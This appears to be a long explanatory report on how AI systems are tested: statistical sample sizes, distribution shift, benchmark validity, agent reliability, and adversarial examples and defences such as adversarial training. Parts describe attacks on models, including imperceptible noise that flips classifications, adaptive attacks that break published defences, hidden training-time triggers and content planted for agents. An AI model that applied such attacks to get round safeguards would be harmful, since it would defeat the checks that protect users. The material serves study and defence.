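NIST (2025) sorts the goals of attacks on machine learning into disrupting availability, violating integrity and compromising privacy. The dishonest clinic wants to violate integrity, specifically by making healthy lungs look diseased, so an attack that hides tumours would be useless to it.

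An attack is white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, black-box if they know little or nothing about its internal workings, and grey-box if their knowledge is somewhere in between. For example, the attack is grey-box if the clinic's engineer has read a paper on the model's design but has never seen its weights. Real attackers seldom have full knowledge, but testers often assume it to find out how bad the worst case is.

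Access means what the attacker can see or change. The clinic can alter its own images and see the software's answers, but it cannot change the training data. For AI agents, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes outsiders who can only plant content where an agent may find it, legitimate users with limited rights, and attackers who compromise a model or tool before it reaches the developer. The survey also separates single attempts from sustained campaigns.

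The number of attempts an attacker can make is a resource, along with money, skill and computing power. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 has a 63% chance of at least one success. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier, so a test that stops after 50 queries may make a weak defence look strong.

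A security test's result holds only for the attacker in the threat model. If the clinic hires a former employee who has a copy of the weights, it becomes a different attacker and the old result no longer applies. In principle, a system that withstands a stronger attacker also withstands a weaker one with the same goal, because the stronger attacker can do everything the weaker one can. This helps only if the testers found the stronger attacker's best attack. NIST notes that researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them against weak attackers, and that more powerful attacks later broke them.

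For the same reason, readers should not directly compare attack success rates from different studies. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, contrasts a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training with a visible patch that degrades a system's performance. These attacks need different access and do different damage, so a 5% success rate for the trigger and 20% for the patch would not mean that the system is four times safer against triggers.

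### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose testers give the software X-rays of n large tumours from scanner B, and it finds them all. If its true miss rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of such a clean run is

(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which the probability of seeing no misses in n tests, (1 − p)^n, is 5%. If the miss rate were any higher, the testers would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

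Three hundred tests without a failure support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below roughly 1%. The exact minimum for a claim of under 1% is 299 tests, since 0.99^298 is just above 0.05 and 0.99^299 is just below it. A claim of under 0.1% needs 2,995 tests without a failure.

Only cases in which the software could fail in the relevant way count towards the total. X-rays of healthy patients do not count, because the software cannot miss a tumour in a healthy patient. If one patient in 200 has a large tumour, the hospitals must X-ray about 60,000 people to collect 299 cases.

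Testing becomes impractical for very rare events. Showing that a self-driving car has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles without one, which fits the "hundreds of millions of miles" that Lin, Guo and colleagues give for severe outcomes. They cite an early study of Waymo's driverless cars that covered 7.14 million miles. Driving that far without a fatal crash would only show that the rate is below about 42 per 100 million miles.

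A test that allows no misses can also fail a good system. Software that misses one large tumour in 1,000, a tenth of the claimed maximum, still has a 26% chance of at least one miss in 299 tests. The testers could instead plan 473 tests and allow one miss. This gives the same 95% confidence in the claim and cuts the good system's risk of failing to about 8%.

They have to choose the plan beforehand, though. Software that misses exactly 1% of large tumours has a 5% chance of passing the 299-case test by luck. A developer who repeats the test with fresh images and reports only the best run has a better than even chance of getting a pass within 14 tries.

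The tests must also be independent. Ten X-rays of the same tumour provide much less evidence than X-rays of ten tumours, as does asking a language model one question ten times instead of ten different questions. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, compares two sets of tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One set contained word problems about simple tables, and the other contained logical arguments to judge as valid or invalid. The models' results varied less when a single table problem was repeated than when a logic problem was, but they varied more from one table problem to the next, so trying a new table problem would reveal more than repeating an old one.

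This arithmetic gives no assurance against an attacker, who can choose inputs that a random sample of hospital images would never include. Adding 299 altered images to the test helps only a little if the testers made them all by one method, because the clinic can use a different one.

### Whether the test cases resemble actual use

The 3/n rule assumes the test cases are a random sample of the cases the software will be used on. If all 299 tumours come from a research archive of unusually clear images, the bound applies to the archive and may be far too optimistic for a busy ward. More images from the same archive would tighten the bound but would not make it more relevant to the ward.

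Mukundan and colleagues cite research on pneumonia detection in which performance varied between hospitals and models could use clues to which hospital an image came from. Developers commonly split one collection of images at random into a training set and a test set, but this would not expose the problem because the same clues appear in both.

A score can also be misleading if the developer trained the model on the test questions, perhaps by accident. In July 2026 NIST announced a testing programme that withholds its data from developers to prevent this, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026).

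A benchmark's questions may be unrepresentative even if they are kept secret. NIST's February publication distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second estimate has a larger margin of error because it allows for chance in which questions the benchmark includes. Two models can therefore show a clear difference on the benchmark but no clear difference on the wider population. Even that wider population may not resemble the questions users ask.

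Mukundan and colleagues argue that an average score does not guarantee performance in the intended use unless someone can justify the assumptions that connect the test data to future use. A hospital using the X-ray software can compare its patients and scanners with those in the test. The assumptions are harder to justify for open-ended conversation, because what a person types next depends on the model's last reply, the interface and the person's own purposes. A statistician can write down a probability distribution over all possible conversations, but real conversations need not follow it.

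*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) reports on a medical study in which language models scored 95% when researchers tested them alone and 34% when people used them. Mukundan and colleagues, describing the same experiment with 1,298 participants, say that users left out information, models misread what users wrote, and users did not always follow good recommendations. The models did have medical knowledge, but this was not enough to support a claim that they help patients.

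Benchmarks are still useful, particularly for refuting claims. In another study that Mukundan and colleagues cite, physicians assessed four chatbots' answers to 222 medical questions from patients and judged 5% to 13% of them unsafe, depending on the chatbot. This is enough to reject a claim that these chatbots never give unsafe advice, though it does not show how often they give it in ordinary use.

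Narrowing the use is probably the most dependable way to support a claim about future use. If a hospital lets a model summarise only discharge notes, in one language and from one records system, it can draw a random sample of those notes and apply the same statistics as for X-rays. The resulting evidence covers only discharge notes.

A developer whose chatbot is already in use can compare a sample of recent conversations with the benchmark. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks* describes such checks as diagnostic, and they need far less data than a full benchmark. A match is reassuring for the current product, but people may ask a more capable successor different things. The comparison also can't show whether a high-scoring answer is good for the patient, because that requires data on what happened afterwards.

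When nobody can justify a distribution, Mukundan and colleagues recommend testing defined scenarios and making a narrower claim. A developer could say that its chatbot advised urgent care in all 300 emergencies the testers wrote. The developer could not infer from this that the failure rate is below 1%, because the testers wrote the emergencies instead of sampling them from real conversations.

A randomised trial avoids much of the guesswork about users, because real people use the system and researchers compare the outcomes with those of a control group. The result holds for the combination of model, staff and working routine that was tested, and applying it elsewhere requires further assumptions. The trial also covers only the outcomes that researchers measured, so it might show that model-written summaries save doctors time but miss that some summaries changed a "possible drug reaction"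 to a "drug allergy".

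## Measuring performance when conditions change

To support a claim that a system will keep working when conditions change, testers have to measure its performance under the changed conditions or similar ones. The test they need depends on what has changed.

### Three kinds of shift

As before, x is an input and y is the right answer. Statisticians write the probability of meeting a particular pair in two equivalent ways:

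P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of the answer y given the input x, and P(x | y) is the probability of the input x among cases whose answer is y.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the relationship between inputs and correct outputs, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, small children might use a voice assistant that was developed with adult speakers. Their voices sound different, but "turn off the light" still means the same thing. A perfect model would still answer correctly because the right answer to each input has not changed, but real models make mistakes because they had few such examples to learn from.

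In label shift, the mix of outcomes P(y) changes, but the distribution of inputs for each outcome, P(x | y), stays the same. For example, flu is more common in winter than in summer but causes the same symptoms. Suppose an app flags 90% of users who have flu and 10% of those who don't. In winter, when one user in ten has flu, half of the people it flags have it. In summer, when one in a hundred has flu, only about 8% of those flagged do, even though the app's error rates for sick and healthy people haven't changed.

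In concept shift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(y | x), changes. For example, when mortgage rates rise, the same house sells for less. A model that predicted last year's prices perfectly now predicts prices that are too high, and training it on more of last year's sales records will not fix the error.

A developer can often detect covariate shift by comparing new inputs with old ones, without knowing the correct answers. Concept shift may leave the inputs unchanged, so detecting it requires recent outcomes, such as sale prices or biopsy results. Real changes often mix different kinds of shift. For example, a hospital that buys a new scanner may also begin to treat sicker patients.

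### When only the mix of cases changes

Suppose a model is right on 95% of cases from group A and 70% of cases from group B. If B makes up a share s of all cases, the overall accuracy is

95% × (1 − s) + 70% × s

The model scores 92.5% when B makes up a tenth of cases and 82.5% when B makes up half, although the model has not changed. It meets a 90% acceptance criterion only if B makes up no more than a fifth of cases.

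If a developer publishes results for each patient group, a hospital can work out the accuracy to expect with its own patients. An overall average does not allow this, and it can also hide a decline. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 93% in group A and from 70% to 68% in group B, while B's share of patients drops from a half to a tenth. The overall score rises from 82.5% to 90.5%, and a manager watching only that number would think the model had improved.

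Splitting results by group also has limits. Each group needs enough cases for a reliable estimate, and someone has to think of the right groups. For example, a split by age and sex will not reveal that the X-ray software fails on images from portable machines.

### New places, later dates and different people

The most direct test is to run the system on data the developer did not have, collected from another site, period or population. Three older studies supported this approach, though later work has complicated the findings of each.

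In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to compare image-recognition models. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, yet the models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, though their ranking barely changed. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom and colleagues argued that a bias in how the team selected the new photographs explained all but about four points of the drop. A lower score on new data may therefore reflect how people made the data as well as a weakness in the model.

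*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2021) is a set of ten benchmarks that test models on the kinds of changes in data that arise in practice. In one, the average accuracy of a model trained to find tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals fell from 93% to 70% on slides from a new hospital. Models pretrained on much larger image collections have since passed 90% on the same test.

The best-known medical case is a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it when Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it independently at the University of Michigan. They measured its AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported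 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed two thirds of sepsis patients while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

Epic has since revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues found that the original version's predictions were little better than chance when made before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis. The model seems to have drawn partly on the doctors' orders for tests and drugs, which would explain how it could look accurate without alerting doctors to much that they didn't already suspect.

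Chatbots face shifts of the same kind, because people's requests change. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied this using a million prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They kept the English prompts and sorted them by date, type of user (early or late adopters, heavy or light users) and place. This gave 192 settings in which the training and test prompts came from different sources.

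In each setting, the study compared two versions of the same small language model. For example, one version was trained on prompts from Tokyo and the other on prompts from California, and both were then given the same 100 prompts from California. GPT-4o judged which answers were better. The study used 81 models fine-tuned from three base models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

The model trained on the other source lost an average of 73% of its comparisons with a model trained on the new kind of data. A slightly worse answer counts as much as a useless one, so this does not mean that its accuracy fell by 73%. The wins also matter, since two equally good models would each lose nearly half the time. When the data differed by date, the older model lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%, a modest disadvantage. The disadvantage was much larger across user groups (87% lost, 2% won) and across places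 (88% lost, 1% won).

The design of the comparisons explains part of the contrast. In the comparisons over time, the rival trained on both the earlier and later months, so the two models' data came partly from the same months. The models in the other comparisons had no such common source. Heavy users also tend to send the same template repeatedly, so the rival may have trained on near-copies of the test prompts.

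Seegmiller and Preum also measured how similar the two sets of prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike (0.61) than prompts from different periods (0.54), yet the losses between user groups were twice as large. As the gap between periods grew, similarity fell and losses rose, but the score is a poor guide to losses across different kinds of shift. The study is good evidence that small specialised models depend heavily on whose prompts they learned from, but much weaker evidence about frontier models, which train on far broader data.

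### Changes that testers make themselves

Waiting for a new hospital or a new season is slow, so testers also alter the inputs directly. With images, they usually add noise or blur, or change the brightness. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) describes a method in which testers apply each alteration at five levels of severity. They then divide the model's error rate by that of AlexNet, an image model from 2012, so that a very hard alteration does not dominate the average.

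When testers corrupt images artificially, for example by blurring them, they know exactly what they changed and can find the amount of blur at which the software begins to fail. But artificial blur may not resemble what a new scanner does to an image, and a developer who knows which corruptions the test uses can train the software on them.

The choice of score also affects which model looks better. Suppose noise raises one model's error rate from 5% to 15%, and another's from 20% to 25%. The second model scores higher on a common robustness measure because it keeps a larger fraction of its original accuracy (94% against 89%). A hospital with noisy images should still choose the first model, because it makes fewer mistakes on them.

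For language models, testers can rephrase a question, reorder the answer choices or change the details. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) changed the numbers in school arithmetic problems and recalculated the answers. In one altered problem, someone sells 30 clips in April and a fifth as many in May, for a total of 36. A model that has learned the method should solve the new version as reliably as the original.

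Barker and colleagues began with problems that the open-weight model GPT-OSS had already solved. On 732 altered problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark, GPT-OSS scored 88%, DeepSeek-R1 81% and Gemma4 74%. The team reports these as drops of 12, 19 and 26 points from a perfect score. A perfect baseline is reasonable for GPT-OSS, apart from any problems it first solved by luck, but it overstates the drop for the other two models. They had very probably not solved all the originals, since DeepSeek-R1 had scored 83% and Gemma4 81% on the full sample of 2,000 unaltered problems. On two sets of shorter, more regular problems, changing the numbers lowered every model's score by less than four points.

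Simulation is useful for testing systems in conditions that are rare or dangerous. A driving simulator can recreate a low sun behind a stopped lorry thousands of times without risk to anyone. But the simulator contains only what its designers put in, and software that reads camera images may react to details of real roads that they left out.

A field trial tests a system in real conditions, but only with the weather, roads or patients encountered during the trial. Hospitals can start with a silent trial, in which the software reads real scans but doctors do not see its answers, so its mistakes cannot affect care. A trial also needs more than one site, since a system can do well in one office and badly in the next, as Anthropic's vending machine did.

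### How the choice of measure can hide a drop

Teachers and journal editors use detectors of AI-written text to decide whom to question, and a false accusation can harm an innocent writer. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a detector works on unfamiliar material. They used texts from ten domains, such as news summaries, restaurant reviews and online debates. They trained the detector on nine domains and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each domain had been left out of training once.

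The detector's average AUROC was 0.934, compared with 0.982 when it had trained on all ten. Shen and colleagues also measured the share of AI-written texts the detector catches when it may wrongly flag only 1% of human-written ones. That share fell more sharply, from 80% to 59%, and was 27% for news summaries.

Even 59% is optimistic, because it assumes a cut-off set to give 1% false alarms on the new domain, and a teacher cannot set one without labelled texts from that domain. The detector gave 60% of 5,000 human texts from unfamiliar domains at least a 95% probability of being machine-written, so a teacher who used 95% as a fixed cut-off would wrongly accuse most of the people who wrote them.

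AUROC can stay high despite these changes because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every human text scores 0.96 and every AI text scores 0.99, the order is perfect and AUROC is 1, but a cut-off of 0.95 flags every text. The two measures can differ even more after a larger shift. Shen and colleagues trained one detector on one benchmark and tested it on another. It had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught only 4% of the AI-written texts at the 1% limit. Developers should therefore measure performance at the cut-off that people will use.

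### Whether agent rankings carry over to new tasks

Companies often choose between AI agents by their rank on a public benchmark. A 2025 competition on maintaining industrial equipment provided a way to test this practice. Teams developed their agents on 11 public tasks, and the organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden tasks about kinds of equipment that the public tasks had not covered. Every entry used the same language model, Llama-3-70B, so the entries differed only in their prompts and the code around the model.

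Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, compared teams' public and hidden results using rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was 0.69 for the 20 teams that competed on planning the work and −0.13 for the 13 that competed on carrying it out.

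In planning, the average score fell by 11.3 points, although the teams' ranking held up fairly well. In execution, the average fell by only 1.4 points, but the ranking changed completely. The public leader dropped from 73% to 45%, and two teams rose from 45% to 64%. A stable average across teams therefore does not guarantee that any one team's score is stable.

The data are too thin to support Patel and colleagues' conclusion that public execution scores carry no signal about hidden performance. Each of the 11 tasks is worth about nine points, and the 13 teams had only five different public scores between them, so luck on two or three tasks could reorder the whole ranking. In a later paper, *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) give a 95% interval for the correlation of roughly −0.64 to 0.45 and treat the result as only suggestive. They also cite an analysis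 of six agent benchmarks in which the rank correlation between benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85.

A public ranking is therefore a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist. A company choosing from that shortlist should compare the agents on considerably more than 11 of its own tasks.

### Does robustness come with capability?

If more capable models were always more robust, developers could skip much of this testing and use the best model they could afford. *Safetywashing* (2024) gives this idea some support. Across dozens of models and safety benchmarks, it found that scores on many of the benchmarks correlate highly with general capability and training compute. A better score on such a benchmark may show only that the model is more capable. The ImageNet retest also supports the idea, since the models that did best on the old photographs also did best on the new ones.

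Researchers can separate the two effects with a measure called effective robustness:

effective robustness of f = acc_new(f) − β(acc_old(f))

Here acc_old and acc_new are the model's accuracy on the original and the shifted data. The function β gives the accuracy expected on the shifted data for a given accuracy on the original data, based on many other models. If models that score 90% on the original data usually score 78% on the shifted data, a model that scores 90% and 83% has an effective robustness of five points. A model that improves in general can become much more accurate on the shifted data while its effective robustness stays at zero.

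Newer evidence on AI agents is mixed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents on general research tasks and simulated customer service. The models were released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The team ran each task five times unchanged and in five rephrased versions. In other runs, they made tools fail a fifth of the time or changed the format of the data. They scored robustness as accuracy under each change divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1.

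Robustness generally improved with model size. Most models scored close to the maximum when tools failed or formats changed, although these changes may have been too mild to reveal differences between the models. Rephrasing the instructions still caused failures, and the latest models handled it only modestly better.

But smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency for each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs, or fails in all five, scores 1. An agent that succeeds in three of the five scores 0.04, because a user can hardly predict what it will do next time. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run.

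The study's overall reliability score, which averages robustness, consistency and predictability, rose only slightly over 24 months while accuracy improved greatly. Reliability rose moderately in customer service and hardly at all in the research tasks. The study used only 26 customer-service tasks and one agent program for each benchmark, and it does not cover models released since mid-2026. It does show that some kinds of reliability have improved along with capability, while others have not kept up.

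Before a hospital uses a model with a new scanner, it needs to test the model on images from that scanner to find out whether it misses fewer than 1% of large tumours. Even if capability and robustness were perfectly correlated, the hospital could use the correlation only to predict which of two models is more likely to perform well with the new scanner, not whether either is accurate enough to deploy.

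### Remedies and their limits

Broader training data can help a model cope with changed conditions, especially when the data come from those conditions. Shen and colleagues trained a detector of machine-written text on student theses and paper abstracts, then tested it on essays from an English-language exam. It correctly classified 73% of them as human-written, machine-written or mixed. After further training on similar essays, it classified 92% correctly. Combining several collections from other sources helped less, and performance on an unfamiliar collection remained well below normal. Developers can only collect examples of conditions they know about, and after a concept shift, adding old data can make the model worse.

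A model can also estimate its confidence and abstain when it is unsure. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and 70 of them are among the 200 cases in which it is least confident. If it declines to answer those 200, it makes 30 mistakes in 800 cases, and its error rate falls from 10% to under 4%. If a shift in conditions spreads the mistakes evenly over all levels of confidence, declining 200 cases leaves 80 mistakes in 800. The error rate is still 10%, even though people have to handle the 200 declined cases.

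Confidence estimates have to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, not just be accurate on average. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which results to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Their confidence estimates also became better at separating successes from failures in customer service, but not in the research tasks, where some of the newest models were worse.

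The text detector is an extreme example of misplaced confidence. On unfamiliar domains, it gave 99.4% of texts a probability below 5% or above 95%, and only 69% of those verdicts were right. Setting aside the uncertain cases would therefore have caught almost none of the errors. Shen and colleagues adapted the detector using ten human-written and ten machine-written examples from each new domain, then combined the adapted detector's verdicts with the original's. At the 1% limit, this raised the share of AI-written texts caught from 59% to 69%, still well short of the original 80%.

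Many designs rely on a person to take over when the system reaches its limits. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) controls the car but requires the driver to stay ready to intervene. It relies entirely on cameras, and a separate function is meant to warn the driver when glare or dust impairs their view. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has identified nine crashes in poor visibility, one fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect the impaired view or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. In several of them, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's own analysis, an updated warning function might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

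NHTSA moved the case to a more detailed stage of investigation in March 2026 and had not reached a finding by July, when it sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In the letter, NHTSA notes that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard. If a system cannot detect when it has reached its limits, it cannot tell the driver to take over, and the handover fails.

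Nine crashes are not enough to calculate a crash rate without the miles driven, and NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to undercounting. In its July letter, the agency therefore asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode. It also asks how far away the system can detect objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare, which would show the conditions in which the system performs poorly.

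When a system cannot handle a condition, the operator can keep it out of that condition. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of a 40-mph road, detected that the water might be too deep, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled the driving software in 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that, on the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive while it worked on a permanent fix. The restriction means fewer trips in wet weather, and it protects passengers only where Waymo can predict a flood before a car reaches it.

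## Testing against inputs altered by an attacker

An attacker can search for the input changes that make a model fail, whereas changes caused by fog, floods or new scanners are not aimed at its weak points. An input altered by an attacker in this way is called an adversarial example. Ben Braiek and Khomh give the example of noise, too faint for a person to see, that makes a model label moles as malignant tumours.

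Random noise usually does much less damage than an attacker's changes of the same strength. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a brightness for red, green and blue. Suppose a simple model adds up these numbers and compares the total with a threshold. If noise moves each number up or down by 1 at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically shifts by about 55 (the square root of 3,072). An attacker who chooses the direction of every change can shift the total by 3,072. Neural networks do much more than add, but small changes can build up in them in a similar way. A model can therefore do well on noisy or blurred images and still fail on almost every image an attacker has altered.

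### The worst-case formula

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the quantity that most later tests try to estimate:

ρ(θ) = E_(x,y)~D [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

This is the worst-case average W(f) from earlier, in researchers' usual notation. As before, x is an input, y the right answer and L the loss. The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, D for the process that produces the cases, δ for a change to the input and S for the set of changes the attacker may make. The term in square brackets is the largest loss that any permitted change causes, and E averages this loss over cases from D. An ordinary test fixes δ at zero.

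If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, ρ is the share of inputs on which the attacker can cause a mistake. The remaining share, 1 − ρ, is the model's robust accuracy. Its accuracy on unaltered inputs is its clean accuracy.

S, the set of changes the attacker may make, expresses part of the threat model mathematically. In the most common test, the attacker may move each number in an image up or down by at most 8 steps on the brightness scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. For an image made of 3,072 numbers, each with 17 possible values, the count of possible altered images has more than 3,700 digits.

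Testers can't try every possible change to an image, so they use algorithms that search for a harmful one. If the search finds one, the model has failed on that image, but if it finds nothing, the image may be safe or the search may have been too weak. Apart from sampling error, the robust accuracy in a published test is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, which a better attack could lower.

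### How published evaluations work

In most evaluations of image classifiers, researchers set a limit on how much each image may be altered, then run a standard suite of attacks, usually AutoAttack. AutoAttack combines four methods, which differ in whether they use the model's weights or only its outputs. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly before any alteration and after every attack. Researchers report robust accuracy alongside clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the model classifies correctly.

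RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies this procedure to more than 120 models. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues report in *RobustBench* (2020) that AutoAttack improved on almost all the robustness evaluations in the original publications. The table below gives leaderboard figures for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes respectively. The attacker may change each number in an image by up to 8 steps.

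| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues (2018 entry) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, highest-ranked model (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, highest-ranked model (2023) | 75.22% | 42.66% |

These records are fairly old. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranked the same CIFAR-10 model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, first. Bunzel noted in *VanillaBench* (July 2026) that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024.

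The highest-ranked CIFAR-10 model is much better than the undefended one, but an attacker can still make it fail on about a quarter of the images. Without an attack, it fails on about 6%.

Thorough testing also takes a lot of computation. Producing one altered image takes dozens of runs through the network, so *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used only a quarter of the test images. Its accuracy figures were about half a percentage point higher than the leaderboard's.

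### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The table understates how much clean accuracy is lost by defending a model. The best defended model scores only 1.1 points below the undefended one, but the undefended model is a much smaller network, and the defended one was also trained on 300 million synthetic images. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers reach 99.5% clean accuracy.

Bunzel compared 186 defended models with several kinds of ordinary model. Models defended against changes of up to 8 steps had lower clean accuracy than ordinary models of the same or a closely related design, by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, where the limit was 4 steps, the average difference was 8.5 points. These figures are rough estimates of how much accuracy the defence itself removes, because Bunzel took the ordinary models' scores from published work with differing training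 methods, and about half of the comparisons used a related design instead of the identical one.

Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an operator can choose between an ordinary model with 99.5% clean accuracy, which fails on every attacked image, and the highest-ranked robust model. If q is the share of images that an attacker has altered, the two models make equally many mistakes when

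5.82% × (1 − q) = 73.71% × q

The left side is the robust model's extra mistakes on ordinary images, and the right side is the mistakes it avoids on attacked ones. The two sides are equal when the share of attacked images, q, is about 7.3%. Below that, the ordinary model makes fewer mistakes. If a mistake on an attacked image does ten times as much harm as one on an ordinary image, the break-even share falls to about 0.8%. The operator of a photo-sorting app could reasonably decline the defence, but the operator of a filter that people constantly try to evade probably could not.

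### Adversarial training

The main defence is adversarial training. For each batch of training images, the developer searches for permitted changes that make the current model fail, then adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the altered images correctly. The developer has to generate new altered images each time because the changes that fool the model differ as its weights change. In the formula, the search approximates the maximum over δ, and adjusting the weights aims to minimise ρ(θ).

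Mądry and colleagues reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with this method. They also found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images. Later entries on the leaderboard score higher in large part because they use larger networks and tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic training images.

Scale helps much less when developers do not train for robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 vision models and found that ten times as much training data reduced the attack success rate by only 3.2% on average. A model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. The tests included random noise and changes of style as well as deliberate manipulation, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would perform in the worst case.

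Adversarial training mainly protects against the kind of change that the developer used in training. A model that has learned to withstand a slight change to every pixel may still fail when an attacker changes a few pixels a lot.

### Why strong-looking defences failed

Many other defences did well in their designers' tests and failed soon afterwards. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on an effect that disrupted the signal attack algorithms use to find harmful changes, so the algorithms failed even though such changes still existed. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these seven completely and one partly, while keeping to each designer's threat model.

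The other two used forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% robust accuracy for the method of Mądry and colleagues, close to the original 46% and the 44% now on the leaderboard. The agreement between these separate evaluations is better evidence than any single score.

Because of these failures, researchers began using adaptive attacks, which a tester designs or adjusts with knowledge of the particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defence papers used them in 2017, about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They attacked 13 recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of them already tested with adaptive attacks, and substantially reduced the robust accuracy of every one. The designers of 12 acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the other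 did not reply.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so they were not a random sample. Still, the result shows that a paper can include an adaptive attack without testing its defence properly. Designers often reused an attack that had beaten another defence without rethinking it for their own. No single attack would have beaten all 13, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this kind of testing.

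The leaderboard's operators partly disagree. RobustBench argues that a standard suite can estimate robustness accurately in most cases if the benchmark restricts which models it accepts. The operators also welcome adaptive tests, publish the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model, and mark entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable. Further testing lowered one entry's robust accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20% and another's from 18.50% to 7.40%. The model MeanSparse would rank first with its 75.28% under AutoAttack, but it ranks second because an adaptive attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

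A standard suite of attacks is a sensible choice for comparing a hundred models of similar design. A developer who wants to rely on a particular defence also needs people who understand it and have time to try to break it, preferably people who did not build it. A reviewer can check their work by removing the limit on how much the attack may change the input. The attack should then reduce any model's accuracy to zero. If it doesn't, it is too weak to show anything about the defence.

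### A guarantee against small changes

A mathematical guarantee avoids the problem of weak attacks because it covers every change within a limit, including those that no tester has thought of. The main method for large networks is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the tightest possible guarantee for it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The system makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy. It then classifies all the copies and returns the most common answer.

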